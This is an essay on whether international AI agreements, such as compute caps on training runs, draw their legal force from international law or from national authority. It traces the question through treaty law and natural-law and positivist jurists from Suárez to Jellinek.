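# The legal basis of international AI agreements: international law as a separate source, or national authority

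## The question, and the legal terms it turns on

The legal basis of an international agreement is whatever gives it legal force. For an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), lawyers can look for that force in international law, which has its own recognised ways of making rules, or in the authority each state already has under its own constitution to regulate companies and make commitments abroad. The source affects whether a government can escape the agreement by changing its own statutes, and whether a company that ignores the agreement has broken any law.

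### What an AI agreement would ask for

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on thousands of specialised chips, in an automated process that sets the billions of internal numbers on which a model's behaviour depends. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this process uses, is the usual measure of scale. It appeals to people who design agreements because the chips are expensive and their supply chain is concentrated, so a government has some chance of finding out who has them. But it is a rough measure of capability, because algorithms and data improve and the same number of operations yields a more capable model from one year to the next.

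One detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and check what their owners use them for. The cap is strict. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the cap would allow. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

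Plans of this type place different duties on governments and companies. Governments have to inspect, exchange information and sometimes refuse permission. A laboratory has to count its compute and apply for permission before a large run. It may also have to let outside testers check for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The owner of a data centre has to report the site and let inspectors in.

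### The example agreement

An invented agreement makes the legal mechanisms easier to compare. No real states have signed it. In it, State A and State B agree to:

1. no training run above 10^27 FLOP without joint approval;
2. declaration of every large AI data centre;
3. outside evaluation of a model before its release;
4. notice of serious incidents within 24 hours.

The cap in clause 1 is a thousand times higher than the one Scher and colleagues propose. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach the cap of 10^27 operations. The four clauses set out what A and B promise but don't specify the agreement's legal form. The same words could appear in a treaty that both legislatures approve or in a joint statement by two ministers.

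### Three questions in one

To ask what gives this agreement legal force is to ask three things:

- What binds A and B to each other?
- What authorises the officials who sign to commit their state?
- What binds the laboratories that train models and the companies that own data centres?

In its *Miller* judgment of 2017, on whether ministers could begin the United Kingdom's withdrawal from the European Union without an Act of Parliament, the UK Supreme Court set out the ordinary position on treaties. A treaty binds the United Kingdom in international law but creates no rights or duties in domestic law until Parliament legislates. Ministers generally need no statute to make a treaty, because they can use the royal prerogative, the powers that remain with the Crown. The court presented the need for legislation to give a treaty domestic effect as a protection for Parliament, since ministers could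 otherwise change domestic law by signing an agreement with a foreign government. So if State A were the United Kingdom and the example agreement were a treaty in force, B could hold the British government to the training cap while a laboratory in London remained legally free to exceed it.

Conversely, A and B might exchange purely political promises, which create no legal duty between them, while each uses its existing statutes to make the cap legally binding on companies.

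### Two meanings of "treaty"

The standard international definition of a treaty, in Article 2(1)(a) of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), is "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law". A treaty may consist of one document or several related ones. Whether a text is titled a "memorandum" or a "declaration" does not determine whether it is a treaty.

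The phrase "between States" excludes a deal between a government and an AI laboratory. The convention also doesn't cover unwritten agreements, or agreements between a state and an international organisation, though Article 3 preserves whatever legal force they have. The hardest phrase to apply is "governed by international law". Kirgis (1997), in *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, says the parties must intend the agreement to have international legal effect. A and B could therefore sign the same four clauses twice, once with that intention and once without it, and only the first text would be a treaty.

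"Treaty" has a much narrower meaning in US constitutional law. It covers only agreements that two thirds of the Senate has approved and the President has then ratified. Kirgis points out that the Senate's vote alone is not enough. Presidents have left several approved agreements unratified, and those are not in force for the United States. According to *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a report for the US Congress, most American commitments never go to the Senate in this way. Many are executive agreements, which bind the country without the two-thirds vote and so count as treaties under international law but not under the Constitution.

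The two usages can coexist because Article 2(2) of the United Nations convention does not change how each state defines the term in its own law. An American official who says an AI agreement "is not a treaty" may be right about the Senate's role, but B could not tell from that statement whether the United States owes it a legal duty. The United States has not ratified the convention, but Mulligan reports that its courts and executive branch generally accept it as a guide to customary international law, the rules that arise when states follow a general practice that they accept as law. However, a witness told a Senate committee in 2016 that the Senate saw important differences between the convention and customary law.

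### The sources of international law

A source of law is a recognised way in which a rule becomes law. In a national system the obvious one is a statute. International law has no legislature, and lawyers usually start from Article 38(1) of the *Statute of the International Court of Justice* (1945), the founding text of the United Nations' principal court. The judges there must apply:

- international conventions, meaning treaties, that set rules which the states in the dispute have expressly recognised;
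- international custom, "as evidence of a general practice accepted as law";
- general principles of law "recognized by civilized nations", a dated phrase that survives from the statute of an earlier court;
- judicial decisions and the writings of leading scholars, as subsidiary means of working out what the rules are.

Strictly, this is an instruction to one court, but it has come to be used as the standard list of sources. It does not include national statutes, or political statements as such. If A and B meant the example agreement to be binding, it would count as a convention. The list is of little use against a laboratory, because under Article 34 only states may be parties to cases before the Court.

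### Monism and dualism

Dualism is the theory that international law and national law are two separate systems. For a dualist, an international rule has no effect inside a country until a national act turns it into national law. The German jurist Heinrich Triepel, who gave dualism its classic form, compared the two systems to circles that may touch but never cross. Malanczuk's textbook contrasts dualism with monism, the theory that both kinds of law belong to one legal order. The best-known monist, the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, traced the validity of all law, national and international, to a single basic norm.

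These terms also serve as rough labels for what countries do. Hernández's *International law and municipal law* ("municipal" means national) notes that in civil-law states, whose law rests mainly on codes, ratification is often enough to make a treaty enforceable at home. Common-law states require something more, such as a statute. In the United States, the treatment varies by provision. Courts apply "self-executing" provisions directly and leave the others to Congress, although those still bind the country towards its treaty partners. According to Kirgis, courts are more likely to apply a provision directly the more specific it is and the more it resembles an act of Congress.

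Dualism and monism are both less accepted as complete theories than they once were. Kirchmair (2024) argues in *Dualism and Kelsenian Monism* that neither can explain the present relationship between international and national law. For instance, international law now addresses individuals directly, which Triepel's version of dualism ruled out.

### Two views of where the force comes from

Monism and dualism are theories of how international law relates to national law. Legal theorists also disagree about why an international obligation binds a state.

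On the separate-source view, the obligation gets its force from international law's own rules. A has a duty to B to observe the training cap because international law contains a rule that agreements in force bind the parties (*pacta sunt servanda*), whatever A's constitution provides. The best evidence for this view is Article 27 of the United Nations convention, under which a state may not use its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty, with an exception for some defects in the authority to consent. If A's duty came from A's law alone, one would expect that duty to lapse when A amended the law. Although the UK Supreme Court insists on the supremacy of Parliament, it too takes the view that no state's domestic law governs a treaty between sovereign states.

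On the domestic-authority view, an agreement's force comes from the will, constitution or legitimacy of each state. A owes B the cap because A's institutions, acting under A's constitution, chose to promise it. Nobody else could have made that promise for them, and in practice A's own officials and courts will carry it out or fail to. The view fits two features of international law, its lack of a central system of enforcement and its heavy dependence on state consent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* identifies as the usual grounds for doubting that it is law. In the passage that opens *The Precarious Rationality of International Law*, the British philosopher H. L. A. Hart adds a more technical doubt. He denies that international law is a fully developed legal system, arguing that no basic rule supplies general tests of which international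 rules are valid. This doesn't prove the domestic-authority view, since a set of rules can bind without forming a system, but it does mean that defenders of a separate source have to show what makes that source authoritative.

Both sides accept that A consented, but they disagree about what role its consent plays. Besson (2010), in *Theorizing the Sources of International Law*, observes that theories of consent are primarily about legitimacy and only indirectly about legality. A's consent may explain why it is fair to hold A to the cap without explaining what makes the cap law. A defender of the separate-source view will argue that consent counts only if a rule already gives it effect. The other side will reply that any such rule is itself only something that states have accepted.

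### The training cap as a test

Suppose that a laboratory in State A plans a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, three times the limit in clause 1.

Whether the clause legally binds A and B depends on what they intended. If they put it in writing and meant it to have legal effect, it is a treaty provision. On its natural reading, A has promised a result, and that result is that no such run takes place without both approvals. If the laboratory goes ahead anyway, A is in breach, and A cannot excuse the breach by saying that its parliament never passed the necessary law. B could take A to the International Court of Justice only if both had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. If the clause was a political promise, B can complain that A broke it but has no legal claim under it.

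A's officials get their authority from A's constitution. Under clause 1, they need the power to conclude the agreement and, later, the power to refuse laboratories' applications, possibly only because B objected. Joint approval in effect gives B a veto over research inside A, and the authority to sign a treaty does not automatically include the authority to enforce that veto against a domestic company. B can usually rely on the signature without studying A's constitution, because Article 7 of the United Nations convention treats heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers as representatives of their states in making treaties.

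The laboratory is bound by the law that applies to it inside A. In a dualist state, that law is a statute, or a licence or regulation issued under one. In a state where ratified treaties apply directly, a court might try to enforce clause 1 as it stands. The figure of 10^27 is precise, but the clause has no penalty or procedure for applications, and it does not specify how to count compute when a developer splits one project into several runs. Even in such a state, the government would probably need implementing legislation, which is national law that turns the international obligation into rules for companies and officials. It would also have to decide whether those rules apply to what the laboratory does abroad. If the run moved to a data centre in State C, the agreement would impose no duty on C, because under Article 34 of the convention a treaty cannot bind a third state without its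 consent.

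## The law of nations as natural law: from Suárez to Blackstone

From the early seventeenth century to the late eighteenth, European jurists treated agreements between rulers as part of the law of nations. Most of them believed in natural law, meaning moral duties that reason can discover and that no ruler enacted, and they thought these duties bind states as well as people. If two kings must keep a treaty only because kings once agreed to keep treaties, one must still explain why that earlier agreement binds. Nearly all of these writers answered that keeping one's word is a natural duty, but they disagreed about how much law nations could add by agreement.

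### Suárez: law between peoples

The Latin name for the law of nations, *ius gentium*, comes from the Romans. The jurist Gaius, in *On Civil Law and Natural Law* (AD 161), applied it to rules that natural reason gives to everyone and that all peoples therefore observe. Later Roman texts included sale and hire under it. The Romans did not use the term mainly for dealings between states.

In *De legibus* (1612), the Spanish Jesuit theologian Francisco Suárez distinguished laws that many states happen to share inside their own borders from laws that peoples must observe towards each other. Both were called the law of nations, but he thought only the second kind properly deserved the name. Isler Soto (2025), in *La naturaleza, características e instituciones del ius gentium según Francisco Suárez*, explains that Suárez classed it as human law because morality does not strictly require its rules.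 Nations introduced it gradually, through custom and tacit consent. Suárez thought these customs could make law for everyone because the human race, however divided, keeps a "political and moral" unity. Fastiggi, an American theologian, reads the passage about this unity as giving natural and international law a common foundation.

The reception of ambassadors involves both kinds of duty. A people could once have refused all ambassadors without injustice, but custom has since made it a duty to receive them. When a ruler admits an ambassador on an implied promise of safety, natural law forbids breaking that promise.

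Suárez treats treaties the same way. The law of nations obliges a ruler to accept a reasonable offer of peace, while the duty to keep the resulting treaty belongs to natural law. On this account, treaties are not a source of the law of nations. Isler Soto compares them to private contracts, which presuppose a general law of contract and oblige only those who make them. Thomas Pink, who edited Suárez's *Selections from Three Works* (2015), traces the duty to keep treaties further back, to Suárez's theory that every obligation depends on a superior's command and that the highest superior is God.

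Suárez also allowed a prince to set aside a rule of the law of nations at home, for instance by abolishing slavery in his kingdom. The historian Brian Tierney finds this position awkward, because if the rule's authority comes from the consent of the whole community of nations, it is hard to see how one member can depart from it. Isler Soto defends Suárez and extends the defence to Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, which bars a state from using its internal law to excuse breaching a treaty. He argues that using Article 27 to prove that international law outranks national law is circular, because national law also claims to prevail.

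He is right about the circularity, but the article concerns only the excuses that a state may offer its treaty partner. It does not require the state's judges to ignore its statutes. Suárez's exception does not help a state that wants to escape a treaty either. Isler Soto accepts that the duty to keep treaties is natural law, which no prince can set aside, although he adds that a treaty binds a state only if it is compatible with the state's constitution.

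### Grotius: the will of many nations

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius gave consent a larger role. In the preliminary discourse to *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625), he distinguishes the law of nations from the law of nature by the source of their rules. When people of many times and places affirm the same rule, he argues, the cause must be either a correct inference from the principles of nature or universal consent. A rule that everyone observes but nobody can deduce from those principles must come from free will, and it belongs to the law of nations. Such rules serve the advantage of states in general, as a country's own laws serve that country.

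Grotius holds that consent binds because of natural law. He describes a family tree in which human nature is the mother of natural law, and the obligation that arises from consent is the mother of civil law, the law of a particular state. Because that obligation takes its force from natural law, he calls nature the great-grandmother of civil law. By the same reasoning, the parties to a treaty decide what it requires, and natural law obliges them to do it.

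The test itself is weaker than the family tree, since many countries can arrive at the same rule without agreeing on anything.

### Hobbes and Pufendorf: natural law alone

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in chapter 30 of *Leviathan* (1651) that the law of nations and the law of nature are the same thing, which left no room for a law of nations made by consent. His earlier *De Cive* explains that a state, once founded, takes on the characteristics of a person, so the precepts that apply to people also apply to states, where they are called the law of nations. In his view, a sovereign has the same right to protect the people that an individual without a government has to protect his own body, and the only court for complaints between sovereigns is conscience.

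In chapter 14, Hobbes applies this to covenants in which both parties promise to do something later. If no common power has the right and the force to compel performance, whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, and Hobbes holds that any reasonable suspicion makes the covenant void. Under a common power that fear is no longer reasonable, so the covenant remains valid.

For Hobbes, suspicion excuses a party from a treaty only if it comes from something new, such as an act that shows an intention not to perform, because a party who knew of a danger when it signed cannot rely on it afterwards. Fear at the time of signing does not cancel a promise either, so a weak prince who accepts a bad peace from a stronger one must keep it until some new and just cause of fear arises. In chapter 22 Hobbes calls leagues between commonwealths lawful, and profitable for as long as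 they last.

In *Of the Law of Nature and Nations* (1672), the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf agreed with Hobbes that the law of nations and natural law are the same. He held that law in the full sense is the command of a superior, and that nations have no human superior. Many countries share rules of contract, but Pufendorf considered this a coincidence, a possibility that Grotius's test leaves out. Each legislator had adopted the rules independently and could change them without asking other countries.

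Pufendorf admits that tacit consent lies behind some customs of war, such as sparing certain people and places. But he thinks a ruler with a just cause may announce that he will no longer follow them, and then has to obey only natural law. In Pufendorf's view, ignoring the customs makes the ruler no worse than a gladiator who wounds his opponent against the rules of the art. Natural law itself protects ambassadors, because it requires nations to seek peace and they cannot make peace without envoys. Critics objected that this doctrine deprived nations of their best protection. Pufendorf answered that natural law protects them better than consent does.

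His argument depends on the premise that law needs a superior. Suárez shared that premise but still accepted a human law of nations. They disagreed about whether the nations together can make law. Francisco de Vitoria, a Spanish theologian who wrote two generations before Suárez, had said that they can, because the whole world is in some way one commonwealth.

### Wolff's world commonwealth

The German philosopher Christian Wolff turned that thought into a system in the 1740s. He argued that a state is a different kind of person from a human being, so natural law must change when it applies to states. Strict natural law also cannot always govern their dealings, so something has to determine which departures from it are acceptable, as civil law does for individuals inside a country. Wolff therefore supposed that nature had founded a great republic, the *civitas maxima*, with every nation as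 a member. The departures that nations must accept from each other formed this republic's civil law, which he called the voluntary law of nations.

Emer de Vattel, a diplomat from Neuchâtel in present-day Switzerland who served the German state of Saxony, set out to make Wolff readable. Wolff had written like a geometry book, and a reader needed sixteen or seventeen earlier volumes to follow him. In *The Law of Nations* (1758), Vattel kept many of Wolff's definitions but rejected his republic of nations. He argued that the members of any civil society have given up part of their rights to the whole, and that some authority can make laws for them and compel those who refuse to obey. He saw neither such a surrender of rights nor such an authority among nations.

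Vattel also denied that nations need such an authority as badly as individuals do. He argued that a state can supply most of its own needs, while a person can barely survive alone. Governments also deliberate before they act, he wrote, and can settle difficult matters by treaty. He thought each state needs independence to do its duty to its citizens.

### Vattel's four kinds of law

Without the republic, Vattel needed another basis for the rules that Wolff had derived from it. He divided the law of nations into four parts, which differ in whether and how they depend on consent.

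| Part | Where it comes from | Consent behind it | Whom it binds | Whether states can change or leave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary law | Natural law, adapted to states | None needed | Every nation | No, not even by agreement |
| Voluntary law | The freedom and equality of nations | Presumed | Every nation | No, since Vattel presumes the consent |
| Conventional law | Treaties | Express | The parties only | The parties choose the terms and must then keep them |
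| Customary law | Long usage | Tacit | Nations that have adopted the usage | A nation may declare that it will stop observing a custom |

The necessary law includes a duty to contribute to the welfare of other nations, though a nation's duties to itself come first. Vattel calls the law necessary because nations have no choice about it. They cannot release each other from it, and a treaty that violates it is unlawful. Such a treaty is often still valid between the parties, because other nations have no general right to supervise what a free nation does.

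That lack of supervision is also the basis of the voluntary law. Each nation is free and judges for itself what its conscience requires. In a dispute, every side claims to be right, and none has authority to decide for the others. Nations must therefore tolerate some acts that may be unjust, because stopping them by force would destroy the freedom of all. In war, for example, Vattel gives both sides the same rights in the fighting, although at most one can have a just cause.

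He counts the voluntary law as part of the "positive" law, which comes from the will of nations, on the ground that all nations must be presumed to accept it. This is the least convincing use of consent in his system. A nation that objected would be bound just as much as one that agreed, so the obligation really comes from the nation's natural duty to keep up the society of nations.

Consent matters far more for treaties and customs. A state that never signed a treaty is not bound by it. Custom also depends on consent, but states give it through silence and long practice rather than by signing. Nations that have generally followed a custom must keep following it towards each other until they expressly declare otherwise, provided the custom is not unjust. This right to withdraw is much wider than the one in modern customary law.

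### Internal and external obligation

Vattel's other main distinction is between internal obligations, which bind the conscience, and external obligations, which also give someone else a right. The holder of that right may compel performance if it is perfect, but may only ask for performance if it is imperfect.

Whether a state can compel another's help or only ask for it depends on who judges if the help is owed. Suppose State B wants information that State A has about a dangerous AI model. A may have a moral duty to help, but it also has to decide whether sharing the information would harm its own people. As long as that judgment belongs to A, B can only ask. A treaty that requires notice of serious incidents within 24 hours takes the judgment away from A for the incidents it covers and gives B a perfect right to that notice, which B can compel A to honor.

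Stapelbroek and Trampus (2019), in *The Legacy of Vattel's Droit des gens*, connect the distinction to Vattel's political aim of preventing moral disagreement with another state from becoming a right to intervene in its affairs. They also cite the historian Simone Zurbuchen, who rejects the common view of Vattel as a founder of legal positivism, the theory that law depends on human acts such as legislation or consent and not on its moral merit.

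Zurbuchen has the better argument, though the opposing picture is understandable because three of the four parts of Vattel's law of nations are supposed to proceed from the will of nations. In his preface, Vattel writes that treaties and customs derive all their obligatory force from a maxim of natural law, the duty of nations to fulfil their engagements. Without that maxim, his treaties would record what states wanted when they made them but would not oblige them to do anything. Hegel and Jellinek later tried to solve this problem from within the state itself.

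Vattel's account of why agreements bind therefore falls between the two modern views. He holds that a treaty's content comes from the parties' will, as in the domestic-authority view. The duty to perform it comes from outside any state's constitution, as in the separate-source view, but he derives that duty from natural law rather than from a rule created within international law.

### Blackstone: adoption by the common law

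This leaves open how a judge in London or New York should treat the law of nations. William Blackstone, the English jurist whose *Commentaries on the Laws of England* trained generations of British and American lawyers, took up that question in his fourth volume (1769). He claimed that the common law, the law English judges had developed through their decisions, adopts the law of nations "in its full extent" wherever a question falls within that law's scope. The main offences against the law of nations that English law punished were violations of safe-conducts, attacks on the rights of ambassadors, and piracy.

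A legal system can adopt law that it did not create. An English judge may apply French law to a contract made in Paris because an English rule requires it, but the French law still comes from France. Blackstone treats the law of nations in much the same way. He reasons that no nation accepts another as its superior, so none can dictate its rules to the rest, and that these rules come from natural justice or from agreements between nations.

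In 1708, creditors in London had the Russian ambassador arrested for debt, and Parliament responded with a statute that protected ambassadors from such arrests. Blackstone thought such statutes declared an existing rule rather than making new law. On his account, Russia had a grievance whether or not Parliament acted. The statute changed only the position of English courts, officials and creditors.

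A defender of the domestic-authority view can correctly reply that English courts apply the law of nations only through the English rule of adoption, which Parliament could abolish. Abolition would stop English judges from applying the law of nations, but Britain would still have the same obligations to Russia.

Blackstone's doctrine covers the general law of nations, but modern British courts do not extend it to treaties. A new agreement made by treaty would therefore still need the Act of Parliament that *Miller* described.

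### The law of nations in American courts

American lawyers inherited both books. Stapelbroek and Trampus count twelve American editions of Vattel within a century of the first edition. Courts in the early republic regularly applied the law of nations.

The best-known later case is *The Paquete Habana* (1900). During the war of 1898 the US Navy seized two Spanish fishing boats off Cuba, and a lower court had them sold as prizes of war. The Supreme Court ordered the government to pay the proceeds to the owners, with damages. After surveying state practice since the fifteenth century, it found that custom exempted coastal fishing boats from capture. The Court called international law "part of our law", but said that judges turn to custom where no treaty and no controlling executive or legislative act or judicial decision settles the matter. It thus kept Blackstone's doctrine that the common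 law adopts the law of nations, but allowed national decisions to override custom.

In *Customary International Law as Federal Common Law* (1997), Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith challenged a stronger version of the doctrine, which many scholars had come to accept. On this version, customary international law is automatically federal law, so judges may apply it without permission from Congress and it overrides the law of individual US states. Bradley and Goldsmith replied that nineteenth-century courts had applied custom as general common law, a body of shared principles that was not federal law. The Supreme Court stopped federal courts from applying general common law in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938). Since then, they argued, federal courts have needed authority from the Constitution or the political branches to treat custom as federal law.

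The Supreme Court took a middle course in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). Humberto Álvarez Machaín, a Mexican doctor, sued over his abduction from Mexico to face trial in the United States. He relied on a 1789 statute that lets foreigners sue in federal court for wrongs that violate the law of nations. The Court interpreted the statute in light of Blackstone's three offences. It held that judges could recognise a modern claim under the statute only if the international rule was about as widely accepted and precisely defined as those offences had been. Álvarez's claim, based on a detention of less than a day followed by a transfer to lawful custody, did not meet that standard.

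*Sosa* did not settle the general status of customary international law, and Bradley and Goldsmith's historical argument remains serious. But their objection concerns which American institution may turn an international rule into federal law. They do not deny that such rules bind the United States towards other countries, so their argument, even if entirely correct, would not refute the view that international law is a separate source.

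### What binds State A to the training cap

Suppose A and B have put clause 1 of the example agreement into a treaty, and a laboratory in A again plans a run above the cap.

Vattel would place the clause in the conventional law of nations. A has a duty because it expressly promised and natural law requires nations to keep their promises. Before the treaty, A alone judged whether such a run was too dangerous, unless the run violated some perfect right that B already had. The treaty ends that discretion and gives B a perfect right to insist on joint approval, even if A's own experts consider the model safe.

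Vattel's account would be less helpful if the two governments disagreed about the facts. If A said the laboratory was carrying out several separate runs, each below the cap, no judge would have authority to decide the matter unless both governments had agreed on one. Vattel's right of compulsion could ultimately allow force, which the United Nations Charter now forbids in nearly all such cases.

Hobbes would also say that A should keep the promise for as long as it has no new reason to suspect B. But a training cap requires restraint every day, and each state that holds back gives the other a chance to move ahead. If A discovered an undeclared data centre in B after signing, it could reasonably suspect that B was training in secret, and the covenant would be void. Doubts about B's honesty that A already had when it signed would not void it. Although they would not amount to a common power,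 the data centre declarations required by clause 2 would therefore matter more to Hobbes than the solemnity of the signature, because they give each side evidence about whether the other is keeping the covenant.

In his view, the laboratory's position is much simpler because it is subject to a sovereign that can make the cap a law and punish a breach. Its duty therefore does not depend on whether it trusts its competitors in B.

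## Accounts that derive international law from the state itself

Vattel explained why treaties bind by appealing to a natural duty to keep promises. Many nineteenth-century jurists had given up natural law, or thought it had no place in legal science, so they needed another explanation. Some looked for one inside the state, taking law to be an expression of the state's will. They then had to explain how that will could bind a state that remained free to change it. More than a century later, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (2013), in *A New Philosophy for International Law*, started from the state's legitimacy, meaning its moral right to govern. Both approaches are versions of the domestic-authority view, but they lead to almost opposite conclusions when a government wants to leave an agreement.

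### Austin's definition of law

In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), the English jurist John Austin defined law as the command of a sovereign. A command, in his sense, is a wish backed by a threat of harm to anyone who ignores it. A sovereign is a person or body that most members of a society habitually obey and that does not habitually obey anyone else. States have no such sovereign above them, so Austin concluded that the rules between them are not law properly so called. He classed them as "positive morality", the rules set by general opinion, along with the rules of honour and fashion.

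Austin accepted that a government has reason to fear the hostility of other nations if it breaks a rule they respect, and that this fear influences what governments do. He denied only that the fear is a legal sanction.

Austin's definition rules out legal duties for the sovereign at home as well as under treaties, and he accepted that constitutional rules restraining the sovereign are also positive morality rather than law. But Germany's constitution forbids amending some of its principles, and German lawyers treat that limit as law. Anyone who agrees with them has a reason to reject Austin's definition that doesn't depend on international law.

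### Hegel and external state law

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel treated the law between states as the outward-facing part of each state's own law, and called it "external state law" in §§330–340 of *Elements of the Philosophy of Right* (1820). He starts from the premise that a sovereign state has no earthly power above it. States can make contracts as citizens do, and Hegel accepts that they ought to keep their treaties. But no public authority can enforce this duty on states as it can enforce duties on citizens. States may accept an arbitrator or a mediator, but only if they wish to. In practice, Hegel writes, they sometimes act on their treaties and sometimes set them aside.

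Immanuel Kant proposed a league of states to keep the peace. Hegel replied that the league would depend on the agreement of sovereign wills, so it would be no firmer than an ordinary treaty. In his view, when two states cannot settle a dispute, only war can decide it, and each state judges for itself which injuries are serious enough to fight over. He held that a government's highest law in foreign dealings is the welfare of its own state. Hegel allows that some bonds survive even in war, since enemies still recognise each other as states, respect envoys and leave open the possibility of peace. These restraints depend on the customs of nations.

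The German international lawyer Hans Wehberg blamed Hegel for misguiding the whole discipline of international law. In *Pacta Sunt Servanda*, Wehberg (1959) summarises Hegel as holding that treaties are valid only while they contribute to the state's welfare. Hegel's own text is milder, since it includes the principle that states ought to keep treaties. But if the state's welfare is the highest law, a government always has a reason to drop a treaty it finds harmful.

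The idea reached ordinary textbooks, including August Wilhelm Heffter's *Das Europäische Völkerrecht der Gegenwart* (1844), which went through eight editions. According to Wehberg, Heffter called keeping agreements a foremost principle of international law, but also wrote that a treaty creates a right only through a union of wills and only while that union lasts. The editor of the last two editions added that the parties remain bound unless a special reason justifies withdrawal. This correction was necessary because a state most needs a treaty when the other party's will has changed.

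### Zorn: treaties as national law

Philipp Zorn, a constitutional lawyer of the German Empire, turned external state law into a legal doctrine. He held that international law is law in the strict sense only to the extent that it is state law. This view has practical appeal because national statutes have known authors, and national courts and officials apply them, so a lawyer can identify both the rule and the people who will enforce it. In the example agreement, State A's own law would bind both the state and its laboratories to the training cap.

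The drawback is that A and B no longer share a rule. Each has its own law about the cap, and the two laws match only while neither legislature changes them. If A repeals its law, B cannot call the repeal a breach of anything that binds A. This result fits poorly with Zorn's own work as a German delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, where he helped persuade Berlin to accept a permanent court of arbitration, since such a court needs rules that both sides share.

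### Jellinek's theory of self-limitation

In 1878 the jurist Karl Viktor Fricker put the problem as a dilemma, quoted by van de Poppe in *The Authority of International Law* (2018). If the will of each state stands above the common will of states, no objective international law is possible. If the common will stands above each state with an authority of its own, international law exists, but it comes from something other than the state's own will.

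Two years later Jellinek, a young lecturer in Vienna, tried to escape the dilemma in *Die rechtliche Natur der Staatenverträge* ("The Legal Nature of Treaties between States", 1880). He complained in the preface that debates about the foundations of international law rarely go beyond the broadest outlines. He thought that only solving a particular problem could test a general principle, and he chose the treaty.

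Jellinek's answer was self-limitation. Only the state's own will can bind it, but the state can will a limit on itself. He thought states do this constantly at home. A constitution obliges the government to respect its citizens' rights, and a statute obliges officials until the legislature changes it, although nobody outside the state imposed either duty. If a state could not oblige itself, he argued, there would be no constitutional law either. He saw a treaty as the same kind of act, directed at another state.

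American judges had already used similar language. In *The Schooner Exchange v. McFaddon* (1812), two Americans tried to recover a ship that France had seized from them and turned into a warship. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a nation's jurisdiction in its own territory is absolute and that every exception must come from the nation's own consent. He found that the United States had implicitly consented to exempt friendly warships, so the owners lost. But he added that a nation would break faith if it ended such an exemption without notice, and he did not base this duty to give notice on any separate act of consent.

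The language of will also appears in the *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship, and eight Turks died. Turkey prosecuted a French officer, and France objected. The Court ruled for Turkey. In the passage van de Poppe quotes, it reasoned that the rules binding states come from their free will, so judges cannot presume restrictions on a state's independence. However, the Court looked for that will in treaties and in usages that states generally accept. A state can help create a general usage but cannot cancel it alone.

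### Can a state release itself?

The main objection to Jellinek follows from his own premise. A owes it to B to keep the training cap only because A has willed a limit on itself. A is sovereign, so no higher will holds it to that decision, and its will today has as much authority as its will last year. A can therefore cancel the limit by willing something else. A duty that A can cancel whenever it becomes inconvenient does not restrain A, and B has learned only what A currently intends. Wehberg concludes that a treaty has no sufficient basis unless some higher will compels the state to keep its word. He reports that most writers reject Jellinek's theory, and he agrees.

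National statutes seem to survive the same objection. Under the traditional British doctrine, no Parliament can bind its successors, yet statutes are still law. But a statute binds everyone else until Parliament repeals it, whereas a treaty that rests only on A's will can be repealed by the same party that owes the duty.

Jellinek replied, in a passage Wehberg quotes, that the state can release itself from any restraint it has imposed on itself, "but only in legal forms and in creating new limitations". The state remains subject to law, even though any particular limit may change. On this account, before A could let a laboratory exceed the cap, it would have to end or amend the commitment by a proper procedure and put some other legal limit in its place.

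This rules out simply disregarding a treaty, but it does not settle who decides what the legal forms are. If A's own law sets them, A's legislature can vote to leave the treaty, and B is protected only for as long as the legislative process takes. If the forms include notice to B, or B's consent, Jellinek has to explain why A cannot change those requirements too. He must either let A change them or rely on a rule that A's will does not control, which brings back Fricker's dilemma.

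Older theorists of sovereignty had avoided this problem by keeping natural law. The French jurist Jean Bodin, who gave sovereignty its classic definition in the 1570s, taught that nobody can bind himself by his own laws, but that God's law and natural law bind princes, who must therefore keep their treaties. Jellinek thought this illogical. Wehberg reports his argument that Bodin's idea of sovereignty allows only treaties that a state can perform quickly or that settle a lasting situation, such as a transfer of territory. In his view, a lasting restriction on the state's legislative and administrative powers would surrender sovereignty. The training cap is such a restriction, so a government that kept Bodin's sovereignty but dropped his natural law could not consistently accept it.

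Governments have not usually claimed a right to cancel treaties at will. The Paris peace treaty of 1856 limited the number and tonnage of the warships that Russia could keep in the Black Sea. In October 1870 Russia repudiated the limit. The powers, including Russia, met in London in January 1871 and declared that no state can free itself from a treaty, or change its terms, without the other parties' consent. Russia thus accepted in public that it could not end the limit alone, though the declaration arguably just saved appearances, since the powers agreed to lift the limit two months later.

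### Have the critics misread Jellinek?

Von Bernstorff (2012), in *Georg Jellinek and the Origins of Liberal Constitutionalism in International Law*, argues that later critics distorted the theory. Between the world wars, Kelsen and the international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht portrayed self-limitation as a defence of Hegelian absolute sovereignty. According to von Bernstorff, who calls the result a "proto-constitution" of international law, Jellinek wanted to give a scientific foundation to a binding and objective law of an international community. On a generous reading, Jellinek also did not think of the state's will as arbitrary. States have to live among other states, and a state that wants to make treaties has to accept the conditions that make them possible.

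This is a convincing account of what Jellinek was trying to do, but the criticism is older than the interwar period. The German philosopher Nelson (1917) devoted the first chapter of *Die Rechtswissenschaft ohne Recht* ("Legal Science without Law") to Jellinek's doctrine of the state's will, and Fricker's dilemma came before Jellinek's book.

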